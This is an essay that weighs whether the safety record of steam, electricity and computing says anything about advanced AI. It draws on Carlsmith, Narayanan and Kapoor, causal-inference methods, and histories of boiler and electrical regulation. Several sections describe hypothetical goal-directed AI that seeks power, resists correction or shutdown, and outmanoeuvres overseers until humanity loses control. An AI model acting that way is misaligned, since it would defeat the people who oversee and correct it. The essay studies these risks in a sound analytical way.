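# Were past technologies safe because they had no goals, and does their record apply to AI?

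## The objection and the safety record it disputes

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy comes to use, that keeps improving for decades, and that prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed these three criteria, and the usual examples are steam, electricity and computing. Electricity began as a way to light streets and rooms, went on to drive trams and factory machines, and made radio and the computer possible. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor retell Paul A. David's history of electrification, in which the gains did not show up in the productivity statistics until nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station. Factory owners first had to redesign their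 buildings around the production line.

These technologies hurt many people. The Industrial Revolution brought crowded cities and harsh working conditions, and steamboat, mining, meatpacking and aviation companies all went through periods of competing at the expense of safety. The technologies were "safe" only in the narrow sense that none caused a catastrophe on the scale of a whole civilisation. Climate change, which coal and petrol engines started, is harder to classify because nobody yet knows how it will end.

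Some people take this record as evidence about AI. They are reasoning from a reference class, a group of past cases used to judge how likely something is in a new case. A car insurer, for example, cannot know whether a particular nineteen-year-old will crash next year, so it looks at how often similar drivers have crashed. The price it charges depends a good deal on whether "similar" means all drivers or only teenagers with fast cars.

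The argument is that electricity and computing changed nearly everything about how people live and work, and neither caused a civilisation-wide catastrophe. On this view, AI is another technology of their kind, so it probably won't cause one either. The last step applies the safety record of the older technologies to AI.

There is a decent argument for judging AI by a class as broad as past technologies. A broad class offers many cases to count, and there are none yet of AI systems that surpass people at most things becoming widespread. People who reason this way often also point out that every generation thought its own machines were the exception.

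Narayanan and Kapoor use past technologies mainly to argue about how fast AI will spread and who will control it. They contrast AI with car accidents, where insurers have a solid record to go on, and conclude that AI risk has no useful reference class. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes this passage to dispute it. Readers often take Narayanan and Kapoor to be arguing that AI won't destroy us simply because electricity didn't, but that is not quite their argument.

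### What the objection claims

The main objection to applying the safety record of past technologies to AI is that technologies such as electricity had no goals. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, contains the clearest early statement of this objection. Carlsmith argues that a plane crash or nuclear meltdown can do terrible damage, but the damage is passive. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to avoid the clean-up. An AI system that pursued objectives in conflict with human ones might try, and might be cleverer than the people in charge of the clean-up. Carlsmith grants that pathogens and computer viruses are a closer analogy than contamination because they are optimised for copying themselves, but they lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence.

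This point matters to the safety record because much of that record consists of people correcting mistakes. When boilers burst, engineers worked out why and built better ones, and the boilers had no way to interfere. Carlsmith argues similarly that AI systems that do not seek power could still do a lot of harm, but only as much as their existing power allowed, and they would not fight to keep that power when people intervened. It is then hard to see why people would fail to notice and contain the problem before it threatened everyone.

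A goal-directed system changes its behaviour to bring about or keep a particular state of the world. A thermostat does this in a very limited way. An agent is a goal-directed system that chooses and carries out its own sequence of actions, as a person does when planning and taking a trip. Carlsmith uses a similar but more demanding notion, "agentic planning", which requires a system to make and execute plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, meets that standard. Thermostats and forest fires do not, and neither does a language model that merely writes a business plan on request.

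*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, defines agents by complex behaviour that tends to bring about particular states of affairs. It does not claim that AI systems feel any desire for those states. Philosophers disagree about what more, if anything, it takes to have a goal, but the objection can start from this behavioural definition without assuming that AI systems have feelings.

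Autonomy is how much a system does without a person approving each step. It is different from having goals, though the objection usually confuses the two. A chess program that only suggests moves to a human player is working towards a win but has no autonomy. A music box, once wound, plays without anyone's approval but has no goal. An AI system's autonomy depends on the whole system, not just the underlying model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates three layers: a language model generates outputs, an agent adds the machinery for selecting and executing actions, and a deployed service adds infrastructure, permissions and an organisation responsible for it.

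Capability is what a system can do when given the means to do it. Power is the ability to change one's surroundings, and it depends on resources, access and authority as well as capability. A program that can write flawless payment orders has a capability, and it gains power when somebody connects it to a bank's accounts. Carlsmith worries that power would be useful to agents with very different objectives, a thesis called instrumental convergence.

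With those terms, the objection comes to this:

1. Past general-purpose technologies had no goals and could not act without people.
2. That is why they caused no civilisation-wide catastrophe.
3. Advanced AI has goals and can act without people.
4. So the safety record of past technologies does not transfer to advanced AI.

People who raise the objection seldom make clear whether they are claiming that past technologies were safe *because* they had no goals. The strong form of the objection includes this causal claim, so it is true only if a technology such as electricity would have been much more dangerous had it pursued goals of its own. The weak form holds only that no general-purpose technology in the record pursued goals and acted alone, so the record contains no evidence of what happens when one does.

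Suppose a drug trial enrols only adults and nobody falls ill. One doctor might argue that infants should avoid the drug because adult livers broke it down and infant livers work differently. A more cautious doctor would note only that no infants took part. If the drug turns out to be harmless because it is mild, and the liver played no role, the first doctor was wrong about the cause, but the second is still right that the drug wasn't tested on infants.

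Suppose electricity was safe because people adopted it slowly, which gave engineers, insurers and inspectors forty years to find the faults. Then the strong form of the objection is false. Even so, nobody has watched a general-purpose technology with goals of its own spread through an economy. Slow adoption might also protect people from AI agents, or the agents might find ways around the inspectors, and we can't tell which from the history of electricity.

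The weak form is therefore harder to refute, but it also proves less. If the strong form is right and the absence of goals was the safeguard, building AI agents removes it, and the old record becomes a reason for some alarm. The weak form implies only that the record lacks the relevant case, so one has to look for evidence elsewhere, and that evidence could be reassuring. The weak form also needs some reason to think that goals matter to safety, since every new technology differs from the old ones in some untested respect. Carlsmith's contrast between passive and active damage supplies such a reason, though it is an argument and not an observation.

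Evidence that something other than their lack of goals kept past technologies safe would undermine the strong form. The weak form would be undermined if people already had long experience of living with goal-directed systems they had made or shaped. Bred animals and corporations are possible examples. Carlsmith observes that people already create new non-human agents when they breed animals. He also discusses corporations, but sets them apart because human abilities constrain them and human values guide them.

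Neither form of the objection shows that AI is dangerous. Carlsmith needs six further premises to get from the contrast with fallout to a catastrophe. These include that people will have strong incentives to build strategically aware planning systems, that systems that avoid seeking power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than superficially attractive systems that don't, and that some failures will grow until humanity as a whole loses control. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of the premises to get roughly a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070, then raised the estimate to above 10% in a May 2022 note. Someone could fully accept the objection and still estimate a far lower probability.

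### Who has made it

A broader version of the complaint, which circulated in the effective altruism movement in 2023, concerns the word "technology" itself. Ploughs, glucose monitors, computer viruses and nuclear bombs are all technology, but they share almost nothing that would help predict whether the next item will be good or bad. Forecasting from the whole collection is a "bucket error", which means treating several different things as one. On this account, optimists make the mistake worse by leaving weapons out when they list technology's successes. This is a fair criticism of the most careless form of the inference. It is weaker against an argument from general-purpose technologies, which are a much smaller and more uniform group, and it does not by itself show that goals are the difference that matters.

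Later writers do single out goals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the relation between people and power-seeking AI as uniquely adversarial, because other technologies do not actively resist attempts to limit their effects. "Unique" is a little strong, since some computer viruses switch off antivirus software, though they follow a script that a person wrote. At Davos in January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari said that AI "is not just another tool. It is an agent". He compared it to a knife that can decide by itself whether to cut salad or commit murder, according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*. That comparison is mostly about autonomy, because it describes a knife that makes its own decisions but leaves open what the knife is trying to achieve.

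The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology*, from May 2026, argues against Narayanan and Kapoor, mainly over their choice of reference class. It accepts that electricity may be a sound guide to how slowly general-purpose technologies reshape economies, but doubts that AI belongs in the same class, since earlier inventions gave people better tools for acting on the world and AI can act on the world itself. It also makes the good point that although many past predictions of a radical break were wrong, that can't be enough to rule out the next one, because then no change could ever be larger than the changes before it. The essay mostly does not separate goals from intelligence, and a good part of its case rests on how capable AI is becoming.

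The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to advance very fast, agrees that auditing, monitoring and similar controls might work indefinitely if AI stays "minimally-intelligent and unagentic", but it doubts that AI will stay that way. The group therefore accepts ordinary safeguards for ordinary technology, and the dispute is over how intelligent and agentic AI will become.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* analyses ways that AI could destroy civilisation, but it finds the claim that AI is fundamentally unlike every earlier technology difficult to sustain, because automated planning, adaptive control, learning from feedback and self-copying software all have long histories. On its account, the new features are how widely the same learned abilities can be reused and how easily people can connect them to tools and organisations. If that is right, it is too simple to say that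 past technologies had no goals and could not act alone. Whether advanced AI has goals and can act alone is also a matter of degree. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, points out that many language models had only episodic memory, which severely limited their pursuit of long-term goals. This limit comes from particular designs, which change quickly.

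### The normal-technology view

Narayanan and Kapoor are the best-known defenders of placing AI in the line of electricity and the internet. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, introduces them as a professor and a PhD candidate in computer science at Princeton. They use the thesis that AI is normal technology to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future, and argue that people can and should keep control of it as a tool. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but they added "normal" to distance themselves from people who treat AI as an exception to everything. They don't mean that AI is minor, and the original Knight First Amendment Institute essay accepts that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely. The essay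 presents its picture as the median outcome, not a certainty, and excludes military AI.

The view rests on the claim that many steps lie between a more capable AI system and its effect on society, and that people can intervene at many of them, above all when they decide where and how to deploy the system. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still hold that the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast AI affects society, although they now stress that institutions need serious reform to keep doing their job. The 2025 essay does not try to answer critics point by point, but it contains two replies to the objection. The first is that people choose how much agency an AI system has when they deploy it, and they will allow it less where it has not proved reliable. The second is that a capable system has no power unless institutions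 give it the money, access and authority to act.

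## How much a safety record says about a technology that differs in one respect

Both forms of the objection rest on a difference between AI and earlier technologies, but a difference alone does not make a safety record irrelevant. A bridge that has carried cars for fifty years will also carry cars of an unusual colour, though it may not carry a goods train. An engineer can tell these cases apart because she knows that the bridge stayed up as long as the load never exceeded what the steel could bear. A safety record applies to a new case if the causes of the old result are still present. Applying electricity's record to AI therefore requires some idea of why electricity was safe.

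John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic* (1843) describes several methods for finding causes. The most useful one here would be the method of difference, which compares a case where something happens with a case where it doesn't, when the two are alike in every circumstance but one. If two loaves are made with the same flour, water and oven, and only the one with yeast rises, the yeast made it rise. To apply this method to the safety record, we would need a technology that pursued goals of its own but matched electricity in everything else, including its speed of adoption and its regulators, and no such technology has ever existed.

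Mill's method of agreement looks for the one circumstance that all the cases share. *Mill's Methods of Induction*, an encyclopedia article, illustrates it with patients who have the same disease and lead very different lives, but have all gone without fresh fruit and vegetables. Past technologies are less helpful cases because they share too much. They had no goals, but they also spread slowly and needed people to run them, and any of these might explain their safety. Mill saw the same difficulty with a pendulum, since the earth and the sun are both present whenever it swings and nobody can remove the earth to see what happens.

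When a suspected cause can't be removed, Mill proposed varying it and watching whether the effect varies too. That is a good reason to look at thermostats, farm animals and corporations, which pursue goals to different degrees. But Mill also admitted that his methods assume, for simplicity, that each effect has a single cause. Electricity may have been safe for one reason and computing for another. So the record alone can't establish either that past technologies were safe because they had no goals or that goals would have made no difference.

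### When a result carries over

Statisticians have a more exact version of the problem. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) defines transportability as a "license to transfer" what experimenters learned about cause and effect in one population to another population, where researchers can observe but not experiment.

Suppose a trial finds that a drug causes a bad reaction in 1% of people under sixty and 5% of people over sixty. If 80% of people in the trial city are under sixty, the overall rate there is 1.8%. In a retirement town where only 30% are under sixty, it will be 3.8%. The trial's overall rate doesn't apply to the town, but anyone who knows the town's ages can work out the new figure from the rates for each age group, which still apply.

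*The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) compares a difference in ages with two other ways populations can differ. Two towns might have the same mix of ages but different hair-dyeing habits, so grey hair is a worse clue to age in one of them. The drug's overall effect then carries over unchanged, and adjusting for hair colour would introduce an error. Or the drug might work by raising a hormone, and raise it more in one town than in the other. Researchers then have to find out how the drug affects the hormone in the new town before they can use the old results.

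The formal method is to draw causal relationships as arrows and mark every place where the populations might differ. The result transfers if one can rewrite the calculation so that the marks appear only in quantities one can estimate by observing the new population. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) describes the task as deciding whether what two populations have in common outweighs their differences.

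Goals, if Carlsmith is right about them, are more like the hormone than the hair dye, because they would change what happens when people try to correct a fault. The safety record of past technologies also has the same problem as the drug trial without infants. If the trial behind the 5% figure had enrolled nobody over sixty, no adjustment could have produced that figure.

Nobody has drawn a credible diagram of this kind for the survival of civilisation, so the method is more useful here as a standard of argument than as a calculation. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers like to list "threats", meaning ways a transfer might go wrong, because this looks prudent, but are much more reluctant to state the assumptions under which a transfer would work, because a clear assumption attracts criticism. The objection about goals is a threat in this sense. To answer it, a defender of the record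 has to state a strong but checkable assumption, such as "whatever kept electricity safe will also operate on AI agents, and their goals won't interfere with it".

### The combination nobody has tried

Worries about AI usually involve a system that both has goals and can outmanoeuvre people, meaning that it can foresee and defeat their attempts to correct or stop it in most situations that matter.

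| | Cannot outmanoeuvre people | Can outmanoeuvre people |
|---|---|---|
| **Not goal-directed** | Steam engines, electricity, most software | No clear past example; a tool that plans better than any expert but pursues nothing would belong here |
| **Goal-directed** | Thermostats, autopilots, farm animals | No past technology |

Neither AlphaGo nor corporations belong in the bottom right-hand cell, which is the one that matters for the argument. AlphaGo is a borderline case because it outmanoeuvres people, but it does so only at Go, and anyone could have switched it off during a game. Corporations sometimes outmanoeuvre their regulators, but they rely on human employees to do it.

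We could work out the risk in that cell from the other three if the effects of the two features simply added up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 1% with neither feature, that goals add one percentage point, and that the ability to outmanoeuvre people adds two. The risk with both would then be 4%. But the features might interact, so that their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. For example, many people take nitrates for chest pain and many others take sildenafil (Viagra), but the two drugs together can cause a fatal drop in blood pressure. No amount of experience with patients who took only one of the drugs would have revealed this danger.

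There is some reason to expect that goals and capability interact. A thermostat set to 20 degrees has a goal but can't stop anyone from unplugging it. A highly capable planning tool without goals has the means to resist correction but no reason to. A system with both would have a reason to resist and some chance of succeeding. Capability could also make goals less dangerous, since a more capable system should be better at understanding what people meant by an instruction. I don't think evidence from systems that lack one or both can settle which effect is larger.

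### Putting numbers on the doubt

Someone who is unsure whether a record transfers can still use it, with a discount:

estimated risk = q·a + (1 − q)·b

Here q is the probability that the record transfers, a is the risk estimated from the record if it does, and b is the risk estimated on other grounds if it doesn't. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a is 5%, b is 20% and q is 0.5. The estimated risk is then 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20%, or 12.5%.

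*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses the same formula for a related purpose. In its example, a report puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion, a figure that holds only if the report's argument is sound. If there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

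They also consider the objection that extra uncertainty could just as well lower the risk, and answer that when the original estimate is extremely low, practically any alternative will be higher. This answer is much weaker when the original estimate is 5%. If someone's other reasons suggested a risk of only 2%, doubting the record would make that person less worried. An argument for alarm therefore has to defend a high value of b as well as show that the record doesn't transfer.

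Narayanan and Kapoor object to this style of reasoning. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay from their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they point out that nobody can use a model to work out how likely it is to be wrong, or how large the danger would be if it were. Both q and b are therefore guesses. Ord and colleagues largely concede this, but hold that even crude guesses can change how one views a very small number. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that the engineers' warnings before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster weren't based on large statistical trials either. When doing nothing is one of the options, people have to decide with rough probabilities or pretend that they aren't using any. Even with guessed inputs, the formula seems to me useful for seeing which guess most affects the result.

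We can also estimate how much to learn from goal-directed systems that were too weak to outmanoeuvre anyone. Suppose these systems have a safe record, which was 95% likely if the general record transfers to AI and 60% likely if it doesn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from new evidence, raises q from 0.5 to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.3), or about 0.61. The estimated risk falls from 12.5% to about 10.8%.

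The risk falls only slightly because weak systems would probably have been safe whether or not the general record transfers. Even in a world where powerful AI agents are very dangerous, a thermostat is harmless because people can unplug it. Another million safe thermostats would add almost no evidence, for the same reason. A safe record from systems that could outmanoeuvre people would be much stronger evidence. If that record had only a 10% chance of occurring when the general record fails to transfer, q would rise from 0.5 to about 0.90 and the risk would fall to about 6.4%.

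Disagreement about b can easily matter more than any of this. Two people could agree completely about the history of technology and both put q at 0.61, but if one puts b at 60% and the other puts it at 6%, their estimates of the total risk will be about 26% and 5.4%.

### Whether AI risk has a reference class

Narayanan and Kapoor, who compare AI with electricity, can't justify a low value for a by counting the technologies that turned out fine, because they hold that AI risk has no useful reference class. Their newsletter essay explains this by placing events on a spectrum according to how useful their reference classes are. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one, and an insurer's estimate of someone's accident risk might shift by about 20% with the choice of data. Geopolitical events are harder. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock noted that a Greek exit from the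 euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Human extinction caused by AI is harder still. People have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, and AI as Normal Technology dismisses all of them as uninformative about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

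The essay also doubts that forecasters' skill can make up for the missing evidence. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38%. Track records won't settle which group is right. Suppose two forecasters always know the true probability, but the first reports it exactly and the second never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.

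Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, used reference classes to estimate a starting probability of human extinction from AI by 2070. The results ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how the classes are chosen and combined. Freitas Groff takes this as a non-speculative case for concern, since even rough comparisons with the past put the risk well above vanishingly small. The wide range is also pretty good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that the answer depends on which classes the analyst chooses. They accept that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree, and that past breakthroughs and catastrophes can offer qualitative insight.

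If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, nobody can get a reassuring number by counting safe technologies, and their own case for continuity has to rest on causes, which it does. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they openly assume that AI is similar enough to past technologies for established patterns, such as gradual adoption, to hold unless specific evidence shows otherwise. They later wrote that the core of their thesis is a causal framework, and that they are not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones and classing AI as normal.

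The Knight First Amendment Institute essay attributes safety to organisations making a system prove itself on less critical tasks before giving it consequential ones. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws, it would be back in the workshop the same day. The essay calls this "not a lucky accident" but a basic feature of how organisations adopt technology. Pearl and Bareinboim wanted people to state this kind of assumption, which would justify applying the record of past technologies to a new one. It could hold for systems with or without goals.

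Scott Alexander, who wrote the AI Futures Project reply with colleagues, doubts that organisations are so careful. He cites the chatbot Grok, which declared itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update and was soon back in service with millions of users. If companies skip tests in low-stakes settings, that is a problem for a theory that relies on testing there, even if a chatbot on a social media site makes no consequential decisions.

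### "Speculative" risks

Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk. In catastrophic misalignment, an advanced AI system acts against its developers' or users' intentions, with disastrous results. By "speculative" they mean that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and more measurements settled which. They contrast this with nuclear war. If an analyst puts the chance of one in the next decade at 10%, that figure mostly reflects how unpredictable events are, and more observation is unlikely to settle beforehand whether a war will happen.

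Alexander thinks the distinction is incoherent. Forecasters have no objective probability of nuclear war to consult. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. Someone with perfect foreknowledge would put both nuclear war and AI catastrophe at either 0% or 100%. Both risks also depend on facts that people could in principle discover, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon or whether future AI systems will behave like agents. The AI Futures Project grants that AI is the harder case, but considers the difference one of degree.

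Alexander also argues that the distinction would be a bad guide even if it were coherent. In early March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps on the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated from its spread in Wuhan, while "base-raters" pointed out that very bad outcomes are rare and that a pandemic required several unproven assumptions. The base-raters were wrong, and Alexander accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of a similar mistake, treating enough uncertainty about a danger as a reason to act as if there were certainly no danger. One example can't show that growthers are usually right, and the reply itself mentions the Halley's Comet scare of 1910 as a counterexample. Alexander's stronger point is that Narayanan and Kapoor are inconsistent, because they take seriously the possibility that AI will erode social trust, though nobody has a precise model of that either.

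Narayanan and Kapoor answered that Alexander mostly talks past them. They have some grounds for saying so here, because they never recommend ignoring speculative risks. They want governments to fund research that would reduce the uncertainty and, in the meantime, to make society better able to absorb shocks. Their asteroid example fits this advice, because YR4 was speculative by their definition and astronomers kept tracking it until the uncertainty was resolved. In practice, the two sides disagree about whether governments should also restrict AI development while the research goes on. Narayanan and Kapoor think such restrictions would concentrate power in a few companies and make society more fragile, whereas the AI Futures Project favours treaties between countries and rules for the largest developers.

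## What else could have kept past technologies safe

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the safety of technology to how organisations test and adopt it. Several other possible explanations also don't involve goals. Perhaps a single failure could do only limited harm, or the harm stayed where it began. New machines may have spread slowly enough for people to learn from accidents, and human operators may have caught most mistakes. Inspectors and insurers may have forced careless owners to improve. People may also have been lucky. Steam and electricity are good test cases because both killed many people and the deaths were usually recorded.

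### Exploding boilers

A steam boiler is a closed metal vessel in which a fire turns water into steam under pressure. If the metal gives way, the steam escapes all at once. The insurance writer Fitch reports in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* that some exploding boilers flew half a mile or more.

The first boilers to alarm the public in the United States were on steamboats. In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) measured deaths from explosions on the western rivers, mainly the Mississippi and its tributaries, relative to the distance passengers and crew travelled. In 1830, the worst year, explosions killed 1.15 people per million person-miles. By 1851 the rate had fallen to 0.08, roughly the death rate for American cars in the 1940s. But traffic grew faster than safety improved, so yearly deaths rose from about 30 in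 1825 to about 150 in 1851.

Much of the early improvement came from mechanics making small changes. Most steamboat boiler explosions happened at or near docks, because the pumps that fed the boilers water ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did. The fire kept burning, the water level fell, and the exposed metal overheated. By about 1850 many boats carried a "doctor" pump, which kept feeding water to the boilers at the dock.

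Congress first tried to make steamboats safer in 1838, with a law that required inspections twice a year but gave no criteria for them. The inspectors' only income from the job was the $5 that boat owners paid them for each visit. Langlois and colleagues found that the law had no measurable effect on safety. After more disasters, Congress passed a much stricter law in August 1852. Inspectors now had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water and pumping it up to one and a half times its working pressure. The working pressure of new high-pressure boilers could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. Inspectors could also put one safety valve beyond the crew's control.

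Langlois and colleagues modelled the logarithm of the explosion rate as a falling trend with a step down after the 1852 law, adjusting for the age of the fleet and how crowded the boats were. The estimated step of −1.049 means that explosions per person-mile fell by about 65% beyond what the trend would have produced (e^−1.049 ≈ 0.35). The same calculation for deaths gives a fall of about 83%. They project that if the earlier trend had continued, the explosion rate would have been more than four times the actual rate in 1853 but less than twice the actual rate in 1860, so the law seems to have brought forward some improvements that would have come anyway. Better water gauges, the doctor pump and a widely circulated government report on explosions also arrived shortly before the law, and may have caused part of the drop.

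It did not end the disasters. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, with a legal capacity of 376 passengers, left Vicksburg carrying more than 2,000 people, mostly released prisoners of war. Workmen had just patched one boiler with thinner metal than the original plate. The captain, a part-owner, earned $5 for each enlisted man and $10 for each officer. The boilers exploded near Memphis, and more than 1,500 people died (Thomson, 2013, *Learning from Ignorance*).

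The steamboat law did not cover factory boilers, and their number grew. In 1880, 170 boilers exploded in the United States, killing 259 people and injuring 555, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, gives 159 explosions for that year and more than 2,000 over the following decade. By 1890, about 100,000 boilers were in service. Typical pressures had risen from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80, and many users went higher to get more work from their boilers.

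The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began combining inspection with insurance in 1866. Fitch reported that about half of all boiler premiums went to inspection, and that inspectors found 1.69 million defects between 1906 and 1915, about a tenth of them dangerous. But in March 1905, a boiler that had passed inspection three months earlier exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts adopted strict rules, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a national boiler code in 1914, despite protests from some manufacturers. According to ASME, 49 of the 50 states have since put parts of the code into law.

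Thomson dates the virtual end of American boiler explosions to about 1970, even though power stations by then used steam at many times the highest pressures of the nineteenth century. The code contributed to this, as did better steel, reliable welding and new ways of finding hidden cracks. FMLink's *Boiler and pressure vessel injuries increase sharply, says report* (2002) gives 12 deaths for 2001, when the US had more than five times its 1880 population. The 1880 and 2001 counts don't cover exactly the same equipment, but the death rate per head seems to have fallen more than a hundredfold.

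### Electric shocks and fires

Electricity was also dangerous at first. In October 1889 the Worcester Spy, a Massachusetts newspaper, reported that electric light wires were killing two or three men a week. That month a telegraph lineman died in the wires above a lunchtime crowd in Manhattan. According to the History News Network, the mayor was furious and moved against high-voltage alternating current. Harold Brown, who campaigned against alternating current, sent Thomas Edison a list of its recent victims. Brown was not neutral, since Edison's rivals sold alternating current, but the deaths were real.

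Fire was the insurers' main concern. *125 and Counting* (Earley, 2021) reports that one group of insurers found that electrical fires had broken out in 23 of the 65 New England mills it covered. At the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, the jute front of the electricity display kept catching fire. The organisers brought in William Henry Merrill, a Boston inspector, who soon founded Underwriters Laboratories, which developed tests and standards for electrical equipment. By 1896 the country had five incompatible wiring codes. Twenty-three people met in New York to replace them, sent a draft to 1,200 others for comment, and finished the first National Electrical Code in 1897. The minutes of that first meeting include a warning that rules as strict as London's would make the business stagnate.

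Rules against electric shock took longer than rules against fire. City inspectors had enforced the fire code for many years before they had adequate rules for preventing accidents to people, according to the Bureau of Standards' *Scope and Application of the National Electrical Safety Code* (1918). By 1918, electricity had been on sale in Manhattan for 36 years.

Accidental electric shocks killed roughly 8 people per million each year in 1915 and about 10 per million in the 1940s, while electricity was reaching many more homes and workplaces. The large fall came later. Ault's *1995 National Estimates of Electrocutions Associated with Consumer Products* gives 810 American deaths in 1985 and 560 in 1995. *Electrocutions Associated With Consumer Products* (Hanway, Massie and Seebruck, 2023) gives 281 for 2020, or fewer than one per million.

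The improvement isn't steady everywhere. Hanway and colleagues found that the death rate from consumer products rose between 2011 and 2020, partly because hobbyists had started burning patterns into wood with high-voltage parts, some taken from microwave ovens. Electrical distribution and lighting equipment still starts more than 31,000 American home fires a year, according to PropertyCasualty360's *The 10 deadliest building fires in US history* (2026).

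### Small failures that stay in one place

Boiler accidents could not have destroyed civilisation, even without inspectors. Marten's *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* lists 1,046 British explosions that killed 4,076 people, or about four each. If all 100,000 American boilers of 1890 had exploded in the same year and each had killed four people, the 400,000 deaths would still have been less than 1% of the country's population.

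If a single failure can do only limited harm, even the worst accidents should stay fairly small when every safeguard fails. The *Sultana* had a badly repaired boiler, a greedy captain and several times its legal load, and about 1,500 people died when it exploded. No boiler explosion killed 50,000. A fatal electric shock usually kills one person, and even an electrical fire has to spread from building to building. The limit on harm is therefore enough to explain why accidents with these machines caused no civilisation-wide catastrophe.

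Failures also tended to stay local. In 1894, thirty-six boilers exploded at the same time in Shamokin, Pennsylvania, without affecting boilers in Boston. Networks have weakened this protection. A grid failure in August 2003 cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. People recovered from both because the damage at each place was limited. Carbon dioxide from burning coal is an exception, since it spreads through the whole atmosphere and people can't repair the damage place by place.

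Advanced AI might have neither kind of protection. A system that runs a power grid or designs viruses could do far more harm than one that recommends restaurants. Many customers also run copies of the same model, so a fault in one copy is probably in all of them. Neither problem requires the system to have goals. For example, a program with no goals would still be dangerous if it reliably taught anyone who asked how to start a pandemic.

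### Time to learn from accidents

People can learn from an accident only if they have time to find the cause and fix it before too many similar machines are in use. If having that time kept past technologies safe, accident rates should fall with experience, and places that adopt a technology in a hurry should suffer more harm. Steamboat accident rates clearly fell with experience, but the evidence on hurried adoption is weaker. Fitch thought boilers hurt more people in the United States than in England partly because of the American spirit of "hustle" and the country's very rapid industrial growth.

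Learning could be very slow. Between 1831 and 1836, researchers at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia deliberately blew up boilers in a quarry. They disproved the popular theory that water inside a boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. Few people on the rivers heard about it, because only 500 separate copies of the report were printed. A government report spread the findings more widely in 1849, more than ten years later.

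But slow adoption can't be the only explanation, because steamboat travel grew about 55-fold between 1825 and 1860 while the death rate from explosions fell by more than 90%. Mechanics could learn during this growth because explosions were frequent, obvious and small. Langlois and colleagues add that builders settled early on one basic engine design, so lessons from one boat usually applied to the next.

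AI developers change their designs much faster than the makers of past technologies did, and software can reach millions of users in a day. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that organisations will take far longer than that to trust AI with consequential work. Even if they are right, the extra time is most useful when early failures are small enough to survive and similar enough to later ones for people to learn from them. A large failure of a new kind could still come after decades of gradual adoption.

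### People at the controls

Human operators could have kept past technologies safe by noticing trouble and stopping the machine. A steamboat, for example, needed somebody to feed the fire, watch the water and open the valves. If operators were what kept machines safe, removing them should generally make accidents more common.

The history of boilers gives only weak support to the idea that human operators kept past technologies safe. Steamboat engineers served apprenticeships as short as three months, and critics accused them of negligence and drunkenness. Operators raised the pressure when they wanted more power. The doctor pump made boats safer by automating a task previously left to the crew's judgement at the dock. Human error was still a factor in 86% of boiler and pressure-vessel incidents in 2001, according to FMLink, although that figure includes faulty design and poor maintenance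 as well as operating mistakes.

Electricity depends even less on an operator acting at each step. A refrigerator switches on without anyone approving the current, and fuses cut off a dangerous current faster than a person could.

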